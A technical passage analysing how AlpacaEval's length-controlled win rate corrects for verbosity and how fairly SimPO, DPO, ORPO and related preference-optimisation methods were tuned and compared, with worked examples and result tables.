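| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4, 15.8, 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6, 30.2, 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2, 15.7, 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2, 25.3, 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4, 9.2, 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8, 19.3, 22.0 | 6.2 |

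The correction works best for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. The LC scores of Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 still varied by about 12 points, nearly twice SimPO's largest LC gain over DPO. Relative to the size of the scores, the variation across the three versions fell from 25% to 10%, so the correction reduces the effect of verbosity but doesn't remove it. Some of the remaining variation may be deserved, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

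### Why preference training lengthens answers

Part of the cause is in the preference data. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, crowd workers preferred the longer one 64% of the time and a GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of human annotators 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as a single human annotator did (65.7%). AlpacaEval's maintainers suspect that the crowd workers' apparent preference for length comes partly from how they collected the annotations.

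Preferred responses also tend to be longer in training sets. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, used 3,200 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The preferred response was at least ten words longer in 1,894 pairs and at least ten words shorter in 1,083. In the other 223, the difference was smaller. A model trained on such pairs can get many of them right just by favouring the longer response.

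DPO's loss can add to the problem, because its reward is a sum over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.02 relative to the reference model. A preferred response of 300 tokens gains 6 and a rejected response of 100 tokens gains 2. The loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about why one response was better.

SimPO divides by the number of tokens, so a uniform increase of this kind has no effect on its reward gap. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and each trained model's average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.82 for SimPO without the division. However, DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so this correlation is a poor guide to how much a model will write, and it is better to measure the length of its answers directly.

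Meng and colleagues also tested R-DPO, which adds a term to DPO's loss to discourage the model from exploiting length. R-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 2.3 points above DPO's in the Mistral-Base setup and 0.6 points below it in the Llama-3-Base setup. Changing the training loss therefore doesn't remove the need to control for length in the evaluation.

### How the correction works

Nobody has the equal-length answers that the LC describes, so Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the verdicts that the judge has already given. A logistic regression adds up several terms and uses the logistic function σ to turn the total into a probability. For evaluated model m, opponent b and prompt x, the predicted preference for m is

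$$q_x=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_m\tanh\!\big(\Delta_x/\text{sd}(\Delta)\big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term captures how good m is compared with b, apart from length. (Here θ is a single number for each model, unrelated to the network parameters θ in the DPO loss.)

In the length term, Δ_x is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's. Dividing by the standard deviation of these differences puts them on a common scale. The formula doesn't subtract the average difference, as full standardisation would, so zero still means that the two answers are equally long. The tanh function then maps the result to between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995, so extra length counts for less and less. The coefficient φ_m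 sets how strongly length affects the verdicts on model m.

The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder for the opponent than others. Each prompt x has a difficulty γ_x, the same for all evaluated models, and ψ_m sets how closely model m's results follow it. The term makes the other estimates more precise because it explains some of the variation between prompts.

The fitting has four steps:

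1. Fit one regression to the verdicts on all the leaderboard's models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1. This gives the 805 shared difficulties γ_x, which then stay frozen.
2. For each model separately, fit θ_m, φ_m and ψ_m to the judge's 805 preferences. The opponent's own θ_b and ψ_b are the same in every comparison, so they can be folded into the model's numbers.
3. During fitting, add a penalty that discourages large coefficients, with five-fold cross-validation as a further guard against fitting noise. This means fitting on four-fifths of the data, testing on the rest, and rotating. The length coefficient φ_m gets a weak penalty of its own.
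4. Set the length term to zero, predict the preference for each prompt, and average the predictions:

$$\text{LC}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

A leaderboard of 128 models has 3 × 128 + 805 = 1,189 parameters, estimated from 103,040 verdicts. A new model adds only three parameters. Each model's parameters are fit separately, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores.

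The formula also keeps two useful properties of the raw win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, because every term is zero. Swapping the model and the opponent flips the sign of every term, so the two scores add up to 100%.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.6. On one prompt, its answer is longer than the opponent's by 0.8 standard deviations. Leave out the instruction term for now. The length term is

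$$0.6\times\tanh(0.8)=0.6\times0.664=0.398$$

The total is −0.4 + 0.398, which is almost zero, and σ(0) is 0.5, so the regression predicts a preference of about 50% for the answers as written. Setting the length term to zero leaves −0.4, and σ(−0.4) is about 0.40. This model looked equal to its opponent because it wrote more, and its length-controlled win rate is about 40%.

If the same model had written an answer 0.8 standard deviations shorter, the length term would have been −0.398 and the predicted preference would have been 31%. The model's LC would still be 40%, so the correction can raise a score as well as lower it.

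The instruction term changes the average slightly. For two prompts with instruction terms of +1 and −1, the predictions at equal length are σ(0.6) = 0.65 and σ(−1.4) = 0.20, which average to 42%. Because the logistic function is curved, averaging the terms before applying it would give 40% instead, so the order matters when reimplementing the score.

### Two simpler corrections

Other people had already suggested simpler ways to correct for length, and Dubois and colleagues compared two of them with the regression.

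The length-balanced win rate is the average of a model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer than the opponent's and its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. Suppose a model wins 50% of 700 prompts where its answer is longer and 30% of 105 where it is shorter. Its raw win rate is 47.4%, and its length-balanced win rate is 40%. The score can be unreliable when one group is small. If only five answers were shorter, one reversed verdict would move that group's win rate by 20 points and the final score by 10.

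The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. It is easy to compute, but the result no longer behaves like a win rate. For instance, a model's score and its opponent's may not add up to 100%.

| Score | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across concise, standard and verbose prompts | Points gained by truncating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
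| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The regression does best on the first two measures, although length normalisation comes close and is harder to exploit by truncation. Dubois and colleagues chose the regression partly because its output is easier to interpret. The regression can also include terms for other biases, such as a preference for lists.

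### How far the validation goes

The last column of the table comes from a test of deliberate cheating. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers, kept only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The truncated answers lost, as they should, and the raw win rate was 3.7%.

A simple regression performs badly on such data. All the short answers lose and all the full-length ones win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts excellent results at equal length. Without the penalty on φ_m, the LC was 25.9%. The penalty keeps the length coefficient small, so more of the losses are attributed to the model term. This reduced the LC to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. Dubois and colleagues report that the penalty had almost no effect on ordinary models. This trick would be obvious in a plot of answer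 lengths.

The main evidence for the correction is that it brings AlpacaEval closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Across 38 models that appear in both, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 with raw win rates to 0.98 with LC win rates. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave p = 0.07 for the improvement, which is suggestive but misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Dubois and colleagues also compared several corrections against this same human ranking, which slightly inflates the correlation of the one that did best.

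The change in ranking fits the idea that some developers had benefited from long answers. Before the correction, a Mistral model trained with DPO scored 34.9% with answers averaging 2,616 characters, while Claude 3 Opus scored 29.0% with answers averaging 1,388. Each of the Mistral model's answers was also the best of 16 samples. After the correction, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus 40.4%. Models trained on human or AI preferences were among those that lost the most places.

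### Why a high correlation can't validate a small gain

A rank correlation over 38 models depends mostly on large differences in quality. If a benchmark swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on through all 19 pairs, its correlation with the true ranking would still be 0.996. A correlation of 0.98 allows more error, with models typically about two places out of position. A benchmark could therefore match Chatbot Arena this well and still be wrong about every close pair.

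The correlation also falls when the models are more alike. LMSYS (2024) compared 20 of the top models on Chatbot Arena and found a rank correlation of 0.91 for LC. The two studies used different models and different Arena votes, so the models' similarity may not explain the whole drop.

Length can account for much more of the difference between two models trained from the same starting point on the same data, such as a DPO and a SimPO model, than between models on a leaderboard. On a leaderboard where scores run from 2% to 50%, a two-point error in the length correction hardly matters, but it could create or erase a gain between two such similar models. Validating a two-point LC gain would require many human judgments comparing those specific models.

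### When raw and length-controlled scores disagree

In one of SimPO's published results, the whole gain over DPO comes from the length correction. For v0.2 of the Llama-3-Instruct set-up, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger model for ranking the sampled responses. DPO and SimPO then had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, but DPO's LC score was 48.2% and SimPO's was 53.7%.

| Set-up | Raw win rate, DPO → SimPO | LC, DPO → SimPO |
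|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 12.5 → 20.8 (+8.3) | 15.1 → 21.5 (+6.4) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 24.9 → 34.8 (+9.9) | 26.8 → 32.1 (+5.3) |
| Llama-3-Base | 15.5 → 20.3 (+4.8) | 18.2 → 22.0 (+3.8) |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 37.9 → 40.5 (+2.6) | 40.3 → 44.7 (+4.4) |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | 47.5 → 47.5 (0.0) | 48.2 → 53.7 (+5.5) |

Response length explains the v0.2 results. DPO's answers averaged 2,000 characters, close to the opponent's 2,049, so the length correction added only 0.7 points to its win rate. SimPO's answers averaged 1,777 characters, 13% fewer than the opponent's, and the correction added 6.2 points.

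Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. SimPO and DPO tie when the judge compares their answers as written, while the regression estimates that SimPO would win at equal length. Ignoring the instruction term, the two LC scores imply that SimPO would win about 55% of equal-length comparisons with DPO. Even without the regression, SimPO matched DPO's raw win rate with 11% less text, which a user who values short answers would count as an advantage.

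Reporting v0.2 only as "SimPO beats DPO by 5.5 points" would mislead readers into thinking that the judge preferred SimPO's answers. The raw scores and mean lengths belong beside the length-controlled win rate.

Mean length doesn't fully explain how much the correction changes a model's score. In the first Llama-3-Instruct set-up, DPO's answers averaged 1,837 characters and SimPO's 1,825, but the correction added 2.4 points to DPO's score and 4.2 to SimPO's, raising SimPO's gain over DPO from 2.6 to 4.4 points. This is probably because each model has its own length coefficient and because two models with the same mean can distribute their length differently over the prompts. Guanaco-13B, an older model, lost half a point from the correction although its answers were shorter on average than the opponent's. About 1.8 points of SimPO's 4.4-point gain therefore depend on details of the fit that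 a reader can't check from the published averages.

Controlling for length can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In the Mistral-Instruct set-up, CPO, another offline method, had a raw win rate 3.9 points above DPO's but a length-controlled win rate 3.0 points below. Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. They suggest that this extra length helps CPO on Arena-Hard, which has no length penalty by default. CPO beat SimPO on that benchmark by 22.6% to 21.0% in the same set-up.

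*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives an example of a raw loss that becomes a tie under length control. It compares two Llama 3 models, one trained with ordinary DPO and the other with DPO on data that included word limits. On the standard AlpacaEval prompts, the second model had a lower raw win rate (22.7% against 25.8%) and shorter answers (285 words against 308). The two length-controlled win rates were 26.5% and 26.3%.

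### The objection that length carries content

A longer answer may be better because it says more. The length-controlled win rate excludes any benefit a model gets from writing more, whether the extra text is padding or needed explanation. If a training method improved answers mainly by making them more thorough, its length-controlled win rate could stay the same.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this objection. It splits the win rate into two components. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which grows with length. The experiments varied each component while holding the other constant, a design described in an earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024).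 Length affected the verdict through information mass. Judges are therefore responding to more than word count, although users don't always want more information.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found something similar in training in *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024). With GPT-4 and PaLM 2 as judges, models fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in standard datasets consistently beat models trained on carefully selected examples. They also remained competitive on tests of factual knowledge. The study concerns supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs, and its judges may have favoured length. The factual tests are better evidence because they don't reward verbosity, but they show only that the long examples did no obvious harm.

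Dubois and colleagues accept the point in principle, and list as a limitation their simplifying assumption that users want to compare answers of equal length. The assumption suits comparisons of training methods fairly well, because a researcher can usually get longer answers from either model by asking for them. It suits comparisons of finished products less well, because users receive answers at whatever length the product gives them.

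### The objection that nobody wrote the equal-length answers

The length-controlled (LC) win rate is a prediction of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. When the model's answers vary in length around the opponent's, this prediction can draw on real verdicts between answers of similar length. There are few such verdicts if nearly all of the model's answers are much longer, so the prediction then depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating length to win probability.

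The length coefficient can also absorb effects unrelated to length. Suppose a model writes its longest answers to programming questions and is bad at programming. Its long answers then lose more often, and the fit can underestimate the judge's preference for length. The instruction term corrects some of this error, because programming prompts may be unusual for every model, but it can't correct for a weakness that only this model has.

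A researcher with the saved answers can test the prediction directly by comparing the judge's raw preferences on only the prompts where the DPO and SimPO answers differ in length by less than, say, 10%. If SimPO still leads by about as much, the gain doesn't depend on extrapolation. This comparison can check the LC win rate but not replace it, because the smaller subset gives noisier results and may contain an unusual mix of prompts.

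### The objection that length instructions still move the score

An experiment in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* shows that LC still varies with response length. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to obey word limits, then gave it a limit for each AlpacaEval prompt. Each limit started at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and the researchers scaled it down in steps to as little as a tenth of that length. The model's LC ranged from 23% to 29% across these limits, although its weights never changed.

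A range of six points is as large as most of SimPO's gains over DPO. A developer could search for the length that gives the best LC and report only that score. But some of the variation probably reflects real differences in quality. A tenth of the space is too little to answer many questions well, and a good metric should fall when the answers get worse. The experiment shows that LC depends on length, but it can't separate remaining length bias from changes in content.

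The researchers conclude that the right length is often undefined. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on where the user will read the answer. They propose stating a word limit in the prompt. In their version of AlpacaEval, an answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the rest as usual. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts and won only 29.2%, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct exceeded it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. This removes the reward for writing too much, but the score now depends on both answer quality and how well the model follows word limits. Two offline methods could score differently only because one of them made the model worse at following limits.

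Dubois and colleagues tested their method only on AlpacaEval, with fairly simple English prompts and one set of judge instructions, and they don't try to fix the other problems of judge models. They call it a step in the right direction. That makes LC a sensible main score for comparing a new method with DPO or SimPO, provided that all the models answer under the same instructions and the raw win rates and lengths appear next to it. LC also has its own standard error, since the fit uses only 805 verdicts per model.

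### What to refit when the judge changes

The retirement of AlpacaEval's default judge also affects the length correction. AlpacaEval stores each model's fitted regression weights alongside its answers and the judge's verdicts. The documentation gives no rule for updating the weights when the judge changes, but the fitting procedure implies that they should be refitted, because almost every parameter depends on the judge's verdicts.

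| What changed | θ, φ and ψ | Prompt difficulties γ | Length differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new trained model | fit for the new model only | reuse | compute for the new model |
| The judge or its instructions | refit for every model | re-estimate from new verdicts | unchanged |
| The opponent model | refit for every model | re-estimate from new verdicts | recompute for every model |

Reusing a length coefficient fitted to a different judge would be a mistake, because judges differ in how strongly they favor longer answers. In AlpacaEval's comparison of judges, one based on GPT-4 preferred the longer answer 60% of the time, while one based on Llama 3 70B did so 79% of the time. A correction fitted to the first would be too weak for the second.

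Estimating the prompt difficulties is the expensive part, because it requires the new judge's verdicts on answers from many models. AlpacaEval provides saved answers from models on its leaderboard, and contributors of a new judge are expected to run it on a minimal set of these models. At about $10 per model, twenty models would cost about $200.

A researcher who can't do this can keep the old difficulties or drop the instruction term, as long as they treat DPO, SimPO and the new method the same way. Either option probably loses little, since the term mainly makes the estimates more precise. If the old difficulties no longer predict the new judge's verdicts, refitting ψ can shrink their influence towards zero. The researcher should report the choice in the paper.

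Some software omits the correction. The EvalScope toolkit's version of the benchmark, *alpaca eval*, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent but doesn't currently support LC, according to its documentation. Its scores are raw win rates, so subtracting SimPO's published LC win rate from one of them would give a meaningless gain.

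## Training and tuning the methods fairly

A gain shows only that one trained model beat another, even with a suitable judge and a length correction. The two models may differ in more than their loss functions, so before crediting SimPO's loss with a gain over DPO, a reader needs to know that the researchers trained both from the same starting point, on the same preference pairs, and with equal care.

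Meng and colleagues describe their tuning in detail, and two other teams have retrained many of the same methods under common conditions. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight losses. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) tested the components of DPO's variants one at a time.

### How far a score can move without a new method

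| What changed | Method | LC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that labelled the pairs: PairRM → ArmoRM | DPO | 40.3 → 48.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning: inside the loss → separate first phase | ORPO | 14.8 → 24.1 |
| Passes through the data: one → three, with some retuning | DPO | 38.0 → 43.7 |
| Learning rate: 5 × 10⁻⁷ → 10⁻⁶ | SimPO | 44.6 → 53.7 |
| Team evaluating Meta's released Llama 3 8B model | no further training | 22.9 and 26.0 |

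Switching to ArmoRM, the stronger reward model used in Meng and colleagues' v0.2 runs, raised DPO's LC by 7.9 points, more than SimPO's largest gain over DPO. A new method trained on ArmoRM's labels but compared with DPO's older score of 40.3% would start about eight points ahead. Better labels also brought the methods closer together on Arena-Hard, where DPO, IPO, R-DPO and SimPO all scored between 35.1% and 36.6%.

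The supervised phase matters a lot for ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization). ORPO's loss includes a supervised fine-tuning term, so researchers usually apply it directly to a pretrained model. Gorbatovski and colleagues reached 14.8% that way with Llama 3.1 8B. They reached 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%, when they fine-tuned the model first and then trained with ORPO's preference term alone. Fine-tuning first but keeping the supervised term in the loss gave only 13.4%, so the extra phase wasn't enough by itself.

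The amount of supervised data can change the ranking too. After fine-tuning on 1% to 5% of UltraChat, a public set of conversations, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods. With about 10% or more of the data, every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, and its best value differs between methods.

Steps after training can also change scores. Meng and colleagues and *RainbowPO* both evaluated Llama 3 8B Instruct as Meta released it, and their scores differ by three points. The difference must come from how they generated or judged the answers. Possible causes are the sampling temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks each token), the chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer), the version of the evaluation software, and chance, since sampled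 answers differ from run to run. If a paper names only "AlpacaEval 2", readers can't rule out any of these causes.

On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 for Mistral-Base, 0.5 for Mistral-Instruct and 0.9 for both Llama 3 set-ups. They chose the Llama-3-Base value by trying five temperatures on a DPO model and used the best one for every method, which would favour DPO if it favoured any method. On Arena-Hard they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

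### SimPO's grid and DPO's

Meng and colleagues argue that earlier papers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so published weak scores for their comparison methods. They tuned every method themselves, searching four learning rates along with each method's own parameters. Based on preliminary experiments, they used a batch size of 128 and a single epoch (one pass through the data) for all methods.

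| Method | Values of its own parameters | Configurations | SimPO's LC gain over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 of β | 12 | 3.8 to 6.4 |
| R-DPO | 3 of β, 4 of the length penalty | 48 | 3.6 to 4.8 |
| SLiC-HF | 4 of each of two parameters | 64 | 8.0 to 17.8 |
| SimPO | 2 of β, 6 of γ | 48 | – |

Running every combination would take 48 runs for SimPO and 12 for DPO. Each SimPO run takes roughly 20% less time because SimPO doesn't use a reference model, but its 48 runs would still need about three times as much computation as DPO's 12.

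A large grid doesn't guarantee a good score. SLiC-HF, an older ranking loss, had the most configurations but trailed DPO in all four set-ups. R-DPO had as many configurations as SimPO but scored at least 3.6 points lower, which is some evidence that SimPO's lead wasn't due only to a larger search.

The range of a grid can matter as much as its size. The lowest β that Meng and colleagues list for DPO is 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched down to 0.001 and found that DPO did best at 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.005 on Mistral 7B. Those values may not carry over, because the two groups' training differed in other ways. But Meng and colleagues also found that a smaller β could help in the Mistral-Base set-up, so their grid may have missed DPO's best score.

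SimPO's best γ was 1.6 for Mistral-Base, the highest value in its listed grid, and 0.3 for Mistral-Instruct, the lowest. For the v0.2 run that reached 53.7%, Meng and colleagues used β = 10 and γ = 3, both far outside the listed ranges. Extending a range is sensible when the best value lies at its edge, provided that every method gets the same treatment. Their appendix lists the chosen settings for SimPO in each set-up but not for DPO, so readers can't check whether DPO's best β was also at an edge.

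### What selection alone can add

Suppose that all 12 DPO configurations and all 48 SimPO configurations are equally good, with a true win rate of 40%. Each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, about the figure that Meng and colleagues print for their Llama-3-Instruct models. The researchers report each method's best score. On average, that score is

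$$40+1.4\,c_n$$

where c_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.63 for 12 draws and 2.23 for 48. The best DPO score is therefore inflated by about 2.3 points, to 42.3%, and the best SimPO score by about 3.1 points, to 43.1%.

SimPO would appear to gain 0.8 points from the larger grid alone, well short of its published gains of 3.8 to 6.4 points. The danger is greater when researchers tune a new method over 48 configurations and run the comparison method once, with settings copied from another paper, because the whole 3.1 points then counts towards the gain.

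Shared prompts make the inflation smaller. Every configuration answers the same 805 prompts, and if those prompts happen to suit this kind of model, all the scores rise together. A shared error can't make one configuration look better than another, so only the unshared part contributes to selection. If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of ρ, the inflation becomes

$$1.4\sqrt{1-\rho}\;c_n$$

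With ρ at 0.75, it halves to 1.1 points for the best of 12 and 1.6 for the best of 48. Each training run also adds its own random variation, which the shared prompts do not cancel.

A wider search can find configurations that are truly better. That part of the improvement remains on new prompts, while the part due to luck tends to disappear.

Gorbatovski and colleagues partially check this by reporting the average score of each method's three best configurations. ORPO had the highest single score on Llama 3.1 8B, 28.3%, but its top three averaged 25.7%. DPO's top three averaged 26.2% and SimPO's 27.0%, each 0.7 points below the method's best. ORPO's first place therefore depends on one configuration. That configuration may be much better than its neighbours, or its score may have been due to chance, and repeating the run would help to tell which.

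### Which prompts chose the winner

Choosing a configuration on the same prompts used to report the result inflates the reported score. Meng and colleagues do not mention separate development prompts. They plot AlpacaEval 2 scores against different values of γ and β, and say they relied solely on automated metrics while developing their models, so they probably chose at least some settings on the benchmarks they reported.

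Other studies have also used evaluation results to choose settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the learning rate for each β by its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. *RainbowPO* used downstream performance to set the temperature for rejection sampling, which selects the responses that go into the preference pairs.

Tuning needs judged answers, and those answers should come from prompts that the final benchmark doesn't contain. Counting how often a model gives the preferred response the higher reward on held-out pairs takes less work, but it can lead to a poor choice. Meng and colleagues found that this accuracy kept rising as they increased γ, while the win rate rose and then fell, so choosing by accuracy would have led them to a γ that was too large.

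When the development prompts are missing, a second benchmark gives some protection against settings tuned to the first. If Meng and colleagues chose their settings on AlpacaEval 2, that choice explains little of SimPO's gains of 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. They also entered their best model, trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B, in Chatbot Arena, where it ranked 25th and the original Gemma model ranked 36th. These rankings come from real users' votes, but they compare SimPO with its starting model rather than with DPO.

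### The learning-rate trade-off

After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users complained that the models had become worse at mathematics and factual questions. The team then retrained the models at lower learning rates and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 LC | GSM8K | MMLU |
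|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Raising the learning rate alone increased the length-controlled win rate (LC) by 14.9 points, more than twice SimPO's largest gain over DPO. The first increase, from 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁷, added 5.8 points and lowered the GSM8K score by less than one point. Doubling it from there added another 9.1 points but lowered GSM8K by 19.6 points and MMLU by 7.4. Someone who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would choose the highest rate despite these losses.

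SimPO didn't necessarily beat DPO by sacrificing mathematics, because both methods did similar damage on another version of GSM8K, which puts five worked examples in the prompt. The starting model scored 68.7%, the v0.2 DPO model 54.5% and the v0.2 SimPO model 55.7%. In two other set-ups, SimPO's gains in chat win rate did come with weaker mathematics than DPO's. SimPO scored 31.5% against DPO's 38.7% for Llama-3-Base, and 35.3% against 40.3% for Mistral-Instruct.

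Adding a supervised term to SimPO's loss restored much of the v0.2 model's mathematical ability, raising its GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1%, but lowered its length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. Meng and colleagues also suggest that the chat template may explain part of the general decline in mathematics, if the tests used a different template from training.

The trade-off depends on the starting model. With Gemma 2 9B, three learning rates between 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ gave length-controlled win rates of 71.0% to 72.4% and GSM8K scores of 87.4% to 88.3%. Meng and colleagues suspect some underlying difference between the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models but haven't identified it. Until that difference is known, each new starting model needs its own capability tests.

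### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat, then trained each model on UltraFeedback with eight preference losses. They tried at least six values of β for every method, usually with several learning rates. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

ORPO and a related method, ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), originally had no β. Both use the log-odds of a response as its reward:

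$$o_\theta(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{1-p_\theta(y)}$$

Here p_θ(y) is the response's probability after normalising for length. Gorbatovski and colleagues multiplied this reward by β, so ORPO's preference loss became

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,o_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,o_\theta(y_l)\big)\right]$$

Setting β to 1 gives the original loss. On the 8-billion-parameter model, tuning β added 3.46 LC points to ORPO and 8.27 to ASFT, beyond any gain from the separate supervised phase.

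Tuning β improved ORPO enough to move it from below DPO to above it. ORPO's best LC win rate was 28.3%, compared with 26.8% for DPO. Without the tuned β, ORPO would have scored about 24.8%.

| Method | LC, Llama 3.2 3B | LC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 |
| ORPO with β | 10.7 | 28.3 |
| Four pointwise methods, including ASFT with β | 10.3 to 10.6 | 20.8 to 23.2 |

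SimPO trailed DPO by 0.9 points on the smaller model and led by 0.8 on the larger one. It led by 3.8 points in Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Base setup, which used the same two datasets and a model of the same size.

This time, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO more thoroughly than SimPO, trying 18 configurations against seven for the 8-billion-parameter model. The SimPO configurations all used the same learning rate and fixed γ at half of β, so the search may have missed SimPO's best setting. SimPO also had a larger lead on Arena-Hard, where it scored 21.5% to DPO's 19.0%, although each score had a 95% confidence interval of about two points either way.

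The loss function still mattered in one respect, which was whether it was pairwise or pointwise. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, so their losses depend only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair. ASFT and the other three are pointwise, so they push the preferred response's reward up and the rejected one's down separately. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods averaged 5.1 LC points more than the pointwise ones, and each of them beat every pointwise method. If the eight methods were ranked at random, the probability of the four pairwise methods taking the top four places would be 1/70, or about 0.014, because there are 70 ways to choose four methods from eight.

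Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pointwise method may use some of the model's capacity to adjust the overall level of rewards, which does nothing to rank the responses. Raising both rewards for a prompt by the same amount usually changes a pointwise loss but never a pairwise one. A small simulation supported this explanation, but pairwise and pointwise methods differed by only 0.5 points on the 3-billion-parameter model. The explanation also can't account for a difference between SimPO and DPO, because both are pairwise.

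They also trained two Qwen 2.5 models on mathematical reasoning and checked the final answers automatically, without a judge model. DPO's average success rate was 30.2% at 7 billion parameters and 32.8% at 14 billion, compared with 28.9% and 31.5% for SimPO. SimPO's search was much larger this time. At the smaller size, they tried 11 values of β and six ratios of γ to β for SimPO, and six values of β for DPO. SimPO's best β was 20 at both sizes, the highest value tried, so a higher one might have done better.

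### Length-normalised DPO

Length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) borrows SimPO's division by response length but keeps DPO's reference model:

$$r^{\text{LN}}_\theta(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Taking the difference between the preferred and rejected responses and using SimPO's reward s_θ gives

$$r^{\text{LN}}_\theta(y_w)-r^{\text{LN}}_\theta(y_l)=s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)-\big[s_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-s_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

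where s_ref is the same reward calculated with the reference model. The expression in square brackets occupies the place of SimPO's γ. LN-DPO therefore has a different margin for each pair, set by the reference model, while SimPO has one margin for all pairs.

| Set-up | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 21.7 | 32.1 |

In Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base experiment, length normalisation accounts for 5.9 of SimPO's 6.4-point gain over DPO. In Mistral-Instruct, adding length normalisation to DPO lowered its length-controlled win rate by 5.1 points. They attribute the difference to the preference data, which had a strong length bias to correct in Mistral-Base, whereas preferred and rejected responses in Mistral-Instruct were of similar length.

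An unsuitable β, rather than length normalisation itself, may also explain some or all of LN-DPO's poor Mistral-Instruct score. Dividing by length makes the reward for a 300-token response 300 times smaller, so matching ordinary DPO with β at 0.1 would take a β of about 30. LN-DPO therefore needs its own search range, but Meng and colleagues don't give one for this experiment.

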